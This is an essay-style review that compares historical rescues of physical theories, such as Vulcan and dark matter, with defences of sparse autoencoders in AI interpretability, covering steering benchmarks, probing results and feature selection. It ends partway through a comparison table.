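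Some writers choose historical cases that suit their argument. *Phenomenological Aspects of Axion-Like Particles in Cosmology and Astrophysics* (2022) begins its review of the evidence for dark matter with the discovery of Neptune and does not mention Vulcan in that passage. In *MOND vs. dark matter in light of historical parallels* (2019), Milgrom compares dark matter to phlogiston and the ether, and MOND to the theories of Copernicus and Einstein. He says openly that he is writing as an advocate.

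The analogy has not favoured either side, because it contains one precedent for each. Antoniou (2025), in *Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?*, gives three other reasons why most physicists chose to work on dark matter:

- It could solve more problems. As well as the speeds of stars, it could explain why spiral galaxies are stable and how galaxies formed in the first place. The faint ripples in the oldest light in the universe are too small for ordinary matter alone to have clumped together in time.
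- It fitted general relativity without any change to the theory. A referee complained that Milgrom's proposal sacrificed accurately checked phenomena to explain poorly understood ones.
- Physicists could test it independently, for instance by looking for the particles.

Antoniou explains why physicists pursued one idea, not whether it is true, and he does not claim that these criteria are the best. But two of them, independent testing and fit with other evidence, are also among the six features used earlier to compare the historical rescues.

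The evidence since then has been mixed. Cirelli and colleagues report that MOND's formula relating speed to mass agrees with measurements of about 200 galaxies, whose masses span a factor of roughly 10,000. They call this arguably MOND's most important successful prediction. Decades of experiments have failed to detect a dark matter particle. This counts against the kinds of particle that the experiments could have found, but much less against dark matter in general, which might interact with ordinary matter only through gravity.

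MOND has needed rescues too. It implies that galaxy clusters contain one and a half to two times as much mass as astronomers can see, and Milgrom suggests that the rest is undetected ordinary matter, such as dead stars or cold gas. In 2017, gravitational waves and light from a neutron-star collision arrived almost together, which ruled out an earlier version of MOND in which they travel at different speeds. MOND's supporters have since built a version that avoids the problem. Cirelli and colleagues say that most researchers still favour dark matter because no change to gravity has convincingly explained all the anomalies.

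Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have borrowed the name "dark matter" from astronomy for features that their tools miss. The evidence for dark matter in galaxies does not support claims about these features.

### How alignment research differs from astronomy

None of these works compares physics with alignment research, so the differences here are inferences. The most important is that the physics theories made precise numerical predictions. Newton's theory implied exactly where Uranus should be, so astronomers could check whether a proposed planet would account for all of the error or only part of it. Einstein likewise knew in 1913 that his early theory explained less than half of Mercury's extra advance.

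An exact measurement also gives less support to a hypothesis that could have fitted many results. Suppose astronomers could measure Mercury's unexplained advance to within about one arcsecond, and an unseen planet was equally likely to cause any advance from 0 to 100 arcseconds. A measurement of 43 would then be about 40 times as probable under a theory that predicts exactly 43 as under the planet hypothesis, even before counting the failed searches for the planet. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) makes a fuller comparison of this kind and finds that the actual data have virtually no probability under Newton's theory with Vulcan added.

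Alignment researchers measure many things precisely, but their claims often do not imply a particular number. For example, the claim that a feature represents politeness does not specify how much politer a model should become when researchers strengthen the feature. If the effect is small, a defender can decide afterward whether to count it as a success or a failure. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating in advance how large an effect they expect.

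An alignment method can also be useful when the theory behind it is wrong. Engineers still use Newton's laws, and Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of planets for centuries. A company that wants to catch a model misbehaving may reasonably care more about how often a monitor succeeds than why it works. But the method's usefulness needs a separate test against the best alternative of similar cost. A defender who first claimed that a method reveals how a model thinks and now claims only that it is useful has given up part of the original claim.

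This matters especially in interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations that meet four conditions, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out:

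- **Model-level:** they concern the network itself, not the larger system around it.
- **Ontic:** they refer to real entities inside the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** they trace a step-by-step chain of causes, rather than a correlation.
- **Falsifiable:** they lead to testable predictions.

On this definition, an interpretability claim resembles the claim that Neptune exists, so the historical cases are more relevant to it than to a claim that a method is merely useful. But the fourth condition is easy to meet, since the Vulcan hypothesis met it too. The general claim that networks contain explanations is hard to refute, because a researcher who fails to find one can always say it is still there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field's success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

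Old evidence is also harder to use in AI than in astronomy. Uranus obeyed the same laws in 1690 as in 1846, so Le Verrier could use observations more than 150 years old. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a result from one model may not hold for the next. Defenders can therefore easily answer any bad result by saying it applies only to older models, and critics can answer good results the same way.

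On the other hand, alignment researchers can usually check a defender's explanation of a bad result soon, whereas astronomers looking for Vulcan could wait years for an eclipse. Researchers can often repeat an alignment experiment within days and try it on several models. The main exception is experiments on the largest models, which outsiders may lack the access or money to repeat.

Experiments that are easy to run also make it practical to register predictions, which means publishing them before the test. Registration would assure readers that nobody adjusted the claim to fit the result, an assurance that Schindler values in prediction. It would also follow Popper's advice to agree in advance on what would count as a refutation.

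But a published prediction is not enough. Le Verrier predicted Vulcan's transits without ever saying how many failed predictions would persuade him that the planet did not exist.

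## Did sparse autoencoders steer models badly because the wrong features were chosen?

In January 2025, the AxBench benchmark found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were far worse than a simple prompt at controlling what a language model writes. Defenders of SAEs replied that the test had used the wrong features, the same defense as in the earlier example of the politeness feature.

### From activations to steering

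A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. Many researchers think that a model instead stores a concept as a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list, and that it stores far more directions than the list has numbers.

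An SAE is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It turns the activations x into a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

The SAE learns W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and σ sets weak values to zero. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The second grows with the total strength of the entries in z, which pushes the SAE to describe each token with only a few of them. Some SAEs count the active entries instead of adding up their strengths. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching row of W₂ is that feature's direction, v.

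Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts an SAE should learn, and this was a large part of its appeal. After training, another language model labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and writing a short description of what they have in common.

To steer a model with a feature, researchers add the feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing:

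x′ = x + αv

Steering has no effect if the strength α is too low, and makes the model write gibberish if it is too high. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) strengthened a feature for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly.

### What AxBench measured

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. For every concept, the model answered ordinary instructions while a steering method tried to work the concept into the answers. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it fitted the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score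 is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

In Jørgensen and Hansen's example, the model's answer about "Bonsoir" got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. When they strengthened a feature for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall.

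| Method | How it works | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Finetuning that learns a small change to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Finetuning that learns a small addition to the model's weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from labelled texts | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activations with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
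| SAE | Uses the feature whose label names the concept | 0.165 |
| SAE with labelled texts | Uses the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, kept the best one and scored it on five other instructions. Their set-up favoured SAEs in two ways. All the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, so every concept had a feature with a matching description. They also based their main results on adding the feature's direction, which scored 0.165, rather than on holding the feature at a fixed value, which scored 0.088.

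The methods that learned from examples had a different advantage, because they could use up to 144 labelled texts per concept. Wu and colleagues therefore used the same texts to search each SAE for the feature that best detected the concept. These features scored 0.917 as detectors, against 0.695 for the features with matching labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they were slightly worse at steering.

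Wu and colleagues still thought that the labels explained at least part of the SAEs' poor performance, because automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. The rescue therefore began with a weakness that they had pointed out. But their search had already ruled out the simplest version of the rescue, in which a feature that detects a concept better would also steer better.

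### Detecting a concept and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a more specific version. They distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text the model reads, from output features, which make the model write about it. Their test for an output feature works as follows:

1. They project the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it favours most.
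2. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and strengthen the feature.
3. They take the token from the list that the model now ranks highest, and multiply its probability by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V the size of the vocabulary.
4. The output score is the increase in this number compared with the unsteered model.

The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in the list of 20. Arad and colleagues found that few features have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in Gemma responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When they strengthened it a great deal, the model repeated "school". A feature for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they steered the model with it, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose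 hair was a mess.

This distinction explains why better detectors did not steer better in AxBench. Computing the output score takes about six seconds per feature and needs no labelled examples of the concept. Arad and colleagues thus turned the objection that the wrong feature was chosen into a rule that others could test.

They applied the rule to the AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
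|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

### How much of the improvement came from selection?

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the scores Wu and colleagues had published. But compared with their own rerun without feature selection, the improvement was 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Averaged over the two layers, about half of the total gain appeared in that rerun, before they removed any features.

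Arad and colleagues suggest that their rerun scored higher because they sampled different instructions or because ratings by a language model are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order in which they averaged and combined the ratings may have contributed too. Judging by their description, Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings for each answer and then averaged the results, whereas Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over five answers. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2) and another does the reverse (0, 2, 2). Each scores 0 on its own, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which combine to 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it raises the score most when a method rarely manages both the concept and the instruction in the same answer.

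Arad and colleagues copied the rival methods' scores from AxBench, so those methods did not benefit from any of these changes. Selection also removes a concept from the SAE average if its feature fails the test, but the concept still counts in the averages for LoRA and prompting. In a separate experiment on randomly chosen features, even a cutoff ten times lower removed about 60% of them. The improved average does not help someone who wants to steer towards one of the removed concepts.

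Selection therefore probably does help, but by less than the headline suggests. Even the selected features scored only about half as much as prompting.

### Other tests of the selection rules

In October 2025, Wang, Hu and colleagues tried the output score on 90 SAEs they had trained for the two Gemma models and Qwen-2.5-3B (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*).

| | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
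|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing features by output score raised steering scores by 71 to 80%, on new SAEs and on a model from a different company. This is good independent support for Arad and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' own rule, in the last row, picks features that greatly change the model's confidence in its next token. It raised steering scores even more, but they compared several subsets of features and kept the best for each SAE, which inflates the result.

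They also found that, given two SAEs, the one with more interpretable features was better for steering only about 65% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The more interpretable SAEs also didn't gain more from feature selection.

A later paper, *From Input to Output* (2026), compares selection rules on 500 AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-2B, measuring the average score at every possible share of concepts kept. This measure deals with the problem of missing concepts, because a rule has to do well whether it keeps many or few. In the paper's own rule, a language model judges descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. This rule did 23.2% better than no selection and 30.5% better than the output score, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no selection.

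Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict how hard a feature must be pushed to steer a model. They looked for the lowest strength at which a feature makes a model refuse at least ten percentage points more requests. They expected a feature to need less of a push if other features point in nearly the same direction, since pushing one also pushes the others. On Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between this closeness and the required strength was −0.55, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It was weaker on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B the method predicted only whether a feature could steer at all, and in the deepest layers the relationship faded. Khan and colleagues had also chosen their candidate features using prompts related to refusal and a filter like Arad and colleagues', so closeness does not replace the search for the right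 feature.

### Choosing features with labels

Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a "partial rebuttal" of AxBench. They thought the SAEs' features were better than their automatic labels, so they replaced the labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post and matched features to the tags they predicted best. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

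With these features and labels, steering Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums. Prompting was still better. The three protocols differ in ways that affect the comparison:

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that count for SAEs | All 500 per layer | Those whose feature passes the filter | The 50 best matches between features and tags |
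| Steering strengths tried | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions for choosing the strength | 5 | 5 | 15, in repeated splits |
| Prompting | Tested | Copied from AxBench | Tested again with the new labels |
| LoRA | Tested | Copied from AxBench | Copied from AxBench |

Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. Separate tuning therefore cannot explain the improvement, although a strength chosen using 15 instructions is more reliable than one chosen using five.

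A bigger problem is that nobody tested LoRA with the new labels. Prompting also improved with them, probably because "baseball" is easier to write about than many of the automatic descriptions, and LoRA might have improved too. The result shows that SAEs with simple, well-matched concepts do about as well as LoRA did with harder ones.

Some of their checks support the claim that the wrong features were chosen. They developed the method on layer 32 without tuning it on layer 17, and it worked on both. They also tested whether AxBench's SAEs had steered badly because they had too many active features per token, and found that this made little difference. But the output score improved their results only modestly, and they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

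A method that needs labelled examples should be compared with other methods that have the same examples. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) come closest to this comparison in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They used texts with and without a desired behaviour either to choose a set of SAE features or to compute a direction without an SAE. On Llama-2-7B, the simplest SAE method produced the desired sentiment 59.7% of the time, against 45.0% for the difference in means and 47.6% for a direction from a trained classifier. The SAE methods also won most of the other comparisons, but on Gemma-2-2B the difference in means beat all four SAE methods on one of the three tasks.

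Liu and colleagues also found that the usual method of choosing features, which ranks them by how differently they respond to the two sets of texts, is not the best. When they randomly replaced half of the top 100 features with lower-ranked ones, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original. Their own method, which adds features similar to the top ones, raised success rates by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points. Better selection can therefore help, but the gains in these experiments were small.

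### What does the rescue save?

None of these papers applies the six features from the historical cases. The ratings below are judgments based on their results.

| | Choosing features by their effect on the output | Choosing and labelling features with tagged texts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test | Passed on 90 new SAEs, failed in a later comparison | Passed on a new layer, failed on Llama |
| Specificity | An exact rule, but no prediction of how much it should help | An exact procedure, but no prediction of how much it should help |
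| Room to hide | Large in January 2025, smaller now | Large in January 2025, smaller now |
| Fit with other evidence | Good | Fair |
| Cost to the theory | Moderate | Large |
| Conduct after failed searches | Good | Good |

In January 2025, AxBench could easily have missed better features. Each SAE had at least 16,000 features, and AxBench had tried at most two for each concept, without choosing them for their effect on the model's output. Nobody had properly searched the rest, just as nobody had properly searched the region beyond Uranus before Neptune was found. Researchers have since found better features using several selection rules, but none steers models as well as prompting does.

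The steady supply of new selection rules may recall Le Verrier's new orbits for Vulcan, but most of these rules improved steering at least somewhat, whereas no transit he announced was ever observed. Defenders have also reported results that weaken their own case, such as Arad and colleagues' higher scores without selection and Jørgensen and Hansen's failure on Llama.

The rescue's main weakness is that it gives up part of the theory. SAEs were attractive because they were supposed to find a model's concepts without labels, in a form that people could both understand and use. Arad and colleagues' rule still needs no labels, but it abandons the idea that a feature that activates on a concept can usually also make the model produce it. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the features people can understand are often not the useful ones.

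Jørgensen and Hansen give up more of the advantage of not needing labels. Their SAE still learns its features without them, but they need thousands of posts tagged by people to choose which features to use. Someone with labelled texts can also train ReFT-r1, which doesn't need an SAE and costs less than a cent per concept, according to Wu and colleagues. Cavendish made a similar concession to keep phlogiston and gained no new predictions from it. But an SAE would be useful if it steered better than other methods given the same labels, and Liu and colleagues' results are some evidence that this can happen.

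Jørgensen and Hansen answer the objection about cost by arguing that steering is valuable for research. They accept that prompting is hard to beat, because companies train models to follow prompts, and they describe steering as controlled damage that is less useful in a finished product. But steering lets researchers check a feature's label, which may only reflect a quirk of the texts used to find the feature. If strengthening the "China" feature makes a model write about China, the label describes something the feature does. Using labelled texts is not a problem for this purpose, and the rating for the concept matters more than the overall score. Their features came close to prompting on that rating.

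SAEs can reasonably be used this way, but that is a narrower claim than the one AxBench tested. It also depends on steering being a reliable check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that the result can change with the steering strength. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose label described statements such as "as an AI, I have no feelings". Without steering, the model made such statements in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. When they strengthened the feature moderately, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher instead, and at twice that strength the statements disappeared. A researcher who tried only one strength could have confirmed or rejected the label, depending on the strength.

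## Do sparse autoencoders fall short because of features not yet found?

SAEs have also done worse than hoped at tasks other than steering, possibly because they have found only a small fraction of a model's features. Chris Olah raised this possibility in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024). His team had trained an SAE that found 13 million features in a version of Claude, including features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street corners there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features.

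A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a feature from examples, so rarely active features are hard for it to learn. Olah compared SAEs to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first. He used the term "dark matter" for features that may always be too rare to find, but left open whether far more efficient training could reveal them.

Olah was warning about a limit of SAEs, not explaining away a bad result. But when an SAE fails at a task, a defender can easily use his suggestion to argue that the SAE missed the relevant feature and that a bigger SAE would find it. The coffee shops show that Claude knows a great deal that nobody has matched to a feature. They are weaker evidence that features are missing, since a model could represent a coffee shop by combining features it uses elsewhere, such as one for coffee and one for a street.

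### What is in the part that SAEs miss?

An SAE's error is e = x − x̂, the difference between the model's activations and the rebuilt ones. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activations:

e = Bx + n

Here n is the part of the error that B cannot predict. They fitted B to 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. B predicted about half of the variance in the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. A similar linear formula predicted the size of the error much better, usually explaining over 90% of its variance. Larger SAEs also tended to make their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

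If the error consisted of features that the SAE had not learned, B should predict much of it, because each missing feature is a direction in x. Engels and colleagues therefore thought that n was mostly something other than missing features. They trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on n left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were slightly less interpretable. Both differences are small, but they fit this view.

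In the middle layers of the Gemma models, n stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew, when the number of active features per token was fixed. If that trend continues, even an enormous SAE will leave n unexplained, along with some of Bx. A better way to choose which features to activate hardly reduced n either. Engels and colleagues concluded that there was room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger."

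Bigger dictionaries should therefore close part of the gap, but probably not all of it. This does not refute Olah, who was counting features rather than measuring error. The argument about n also assumes that features point in nearly perpendicular directions, which is less likely to hold if a model has a hundred times as many features as anyone has found. In some other layers, n did shrink a little as the SAEs grew.

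### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs failed on a concept far more common than any one coffee shop. They tried to detect when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activations, whereas their SAE probes used only one or a few features.

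The team expected SAE probes to work better than linear probes on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and a probe limited to a handful of meaningful features should do so less. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

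The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Linear probes also did worse when they were given the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of x, so the reconstruction had lost some information about harmful intent.

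Smith and colleagues also tested whether the original SAEs fell short because of their training data, which was ordinary text formatted as user prompts and might have lacked features specific to conversations. Further training on real chats closed about half the gap, so this explanation was partly right, but the original prediction still failed.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, and both projects relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs from DeepMind. A defect in that collection could have affected both results, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on a Llama model with different SAEs.

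They asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each task, they picked whichever method did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. When they added SAE probes to the choices, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no consistent benefit with very few examples, imbalanced classes or wrong labels.

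SAE probes often did worse than the standard method on data that differed from the training set. One task was to recognise text containing the phrase "living room". The best feature did not respond to the French phrase, and it scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that read every token instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from about 2% to 19.6%. When they let the standard probes read every token too, that share fell to 8.7%. In a blog post about the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels wrote that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they built stronger baselines. They found this discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to win.

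### Did the probes test the right thing?

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments did not test how well SAEs break activations into concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe work on new data. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few meaningful concepts. If they don't, he argued, that is a problem for interpretability as a whole, not just SAEs.

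The critics accept part of Marks's objection. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a model's true features might help probes only a little, and Smith and colleagues said the results had left them unsure whether even the best possible SAE should win. But the objection does not cover the result for reconstructions. A perfect SAE would lose nothing, so a linear probe would do equally well on the reconstruction x̂ and the original x. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction is a fair reason to think less of SAEs.

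Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that the probing results were not the only reason he had changed his mind. He also cited the failure of several other applications, known defects in SAEs, and the fact that most of the successes were in narrow or contrived settings. He would have been content if SAE probes had come close to linear probes, but he took the clear gap between them as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

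Marks suggested a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. Suppose a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies has learned to rely on gender. Someone could remove the gender features, even without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Marks and his colleagues had done this successfully, but deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. He said this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, though he still thought that few other methods could attempt them.

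### Whose concept of harm?

Another commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own concept, which differs slightly from the one in the dataset. The commenter called it "schmarmful intent" and imagined that it almost always matches harmful intent. A probe built on it would do well in training and then fail on unfamiliar prompts where the two differ. The feature for "living room" could be a real case of this, if the model treats the English phrase as a separate concept.

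The commenter proposed using the probes to predict what the model will do, for example whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. If the objection is right, the SAE probe's disadvantage should shrink, because the label would depend on the model's concept of harm and not on a person's. DeepMind's data would suit this test because the team labelled requests as harmful even when a jailbreak worked and the model complied. Researchers could relabel the same prompts by the model's actual response and retrain both kinds of probe. The commenter reported no such experiment.

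Nanda answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so failing at it counts against SAEs whether or not the model has that exact concept. He is right about usefulness, since a company that wants to catch harmful requests can use the linear probe. But his answer leaves open whether the SAE described the model correctly, which the proposed test could help to show.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

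A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it detects a concept that someone has already thought of. Some defenders therefore value SAEs for discovering things that nobody expected. In DeepMind's own project, for example, one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and similar differences from the data. This also kept the linear probe from learning them, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

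Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in two datasets. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature was active on many sentences that were labelled "grammatical" but looked ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the label in a quarter of cases. In the other dataset, the AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space.

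But the researchers also found both problems with an ordinary linear classifier, by examining the text it responded to most strongly. SAEs were easier to use, because websites such as Neuronpedia already offer descriptions of their features. SAEs might also reveal several separate problems where a classifier reveals only the largest. Kantamneni and Engels suggested that SAEs might win a contest in which people investigate many such questions in a short time.

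Nanda agreed that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery, but was unsure whether the field should make discovery its main focus. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that nobody knew whether SAEs were better for generating hypotheses than methods that take fewer resources, some of which don't require access to a model's activations.

### Autoencoders with random parts

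Researchers do not know a language model's true features, so they cannot count how many an SAE has missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of the features together. They gave every SAE room for exactly 3,200 features and set how many it would use at once.

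When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common features and missed most of the rare ones, as Olah had feared. But their dictionaries had room for every feature, so their size does not explain why they missed the rare ones.

Rarity cannot explain everything either. In a simpler version where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but the other three types of SAE recovered almost none. One of these types found 3 features out of 3,200. All three still explained about two thirds of the variance, so an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

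Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while freezing either W₁ (which determines when each feature is active) or W₂ (which holds the directions) at random values. In a third version, the directions in W₂ could move only a limited distance from a random start. The table gives average scores for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

| | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
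|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| W₂ stays near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| W₂ random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| W₁ random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also asked a language model to guess, from a description of a feature, which texts would activate it. It was right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose directions stayed near their random start. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that SAEs often got similar interpretability scores whether researchers trained them on a trained language model or on one with random weights.

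Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the partly random SAEs "match" the trained ones. No single version in the table matches the trained SAE on everything. The headline score for detecting concepts comes from the version with W₂ random, and the one for editing facts comes from the version with W₂ kept near its start. Across two models and several layers, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

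The limit on W₂ is also looser than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. That still allows a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such an SAE can learn a good deal. But when Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, the scores for detection and editing fell only to 0.637 and 0.681.

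Another objection is that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of features. Korznikov and colleagues answered that people label and steer features one at a time. They also tested groups of five features, and the best partly random SAEs scored 3% to 8% below the trained ones.

Short training might also explain some of the results. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that an SAE's directions were still close to their random start when its reconstruction had nearly stopped improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Bright Liu studied SAEs trained on a small model that does arithmetic. Their reconstructions stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the directions found in separate runs kept becoming more alike for over 1,000. Researchers could test this explanation by training the SAEs for much longer and seeing whether they outperform the partly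 random ones.

The critics have also narrowed their claim. The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised version concludes that current tests cannot show whether they do, and describes itself as a criticism of those tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

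*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, by repeating the tests with different random seeds, following SAEs through training, and scoring SAEs trained on artificial data with known features.

Two of the tests performed badly. At some settings, both gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. One of them builds on the method that Marks recommends and measures how well an SAE can remove an unwanted association, such as the link between gender and profession. Chanin constructed a perfect SAE for the artificial data, and this test ranked it below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. The test is therefore a poor way to check whether Marks's preferred application works, though the application may still work.

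Most of the other measures were too noisy to separate similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four slightly different versions three times each, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven assess reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features.

The most reliable of the quality tests was a form of probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. On artificial data, SAEs that recovered the true features better also tended to score better at probing, with a correlation of 0.82 on one set of tasks. This weakens Marks's claim that probing doesn't measure how well an SAE decomposes activations. But Chanin compared SAEs with one another, so Marks could still be right that a perfect SAE would not beat a linear probe.

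Unreliable benchmarks do not help either side much. If defenders of sparse autoencoders blame the benchmarks for a low score, they must also distrust the high scores. Unreliable benchmarks also do not explain DeepMind's result, which came from a direct comparison with a linear probe.

### Comparing the replies

The ratings below apply the six features from the historical cases, which nobody in this dispute has used.

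| | Features are still missing | Probing is the wrong test | The model's concept differs | SAEs are for discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
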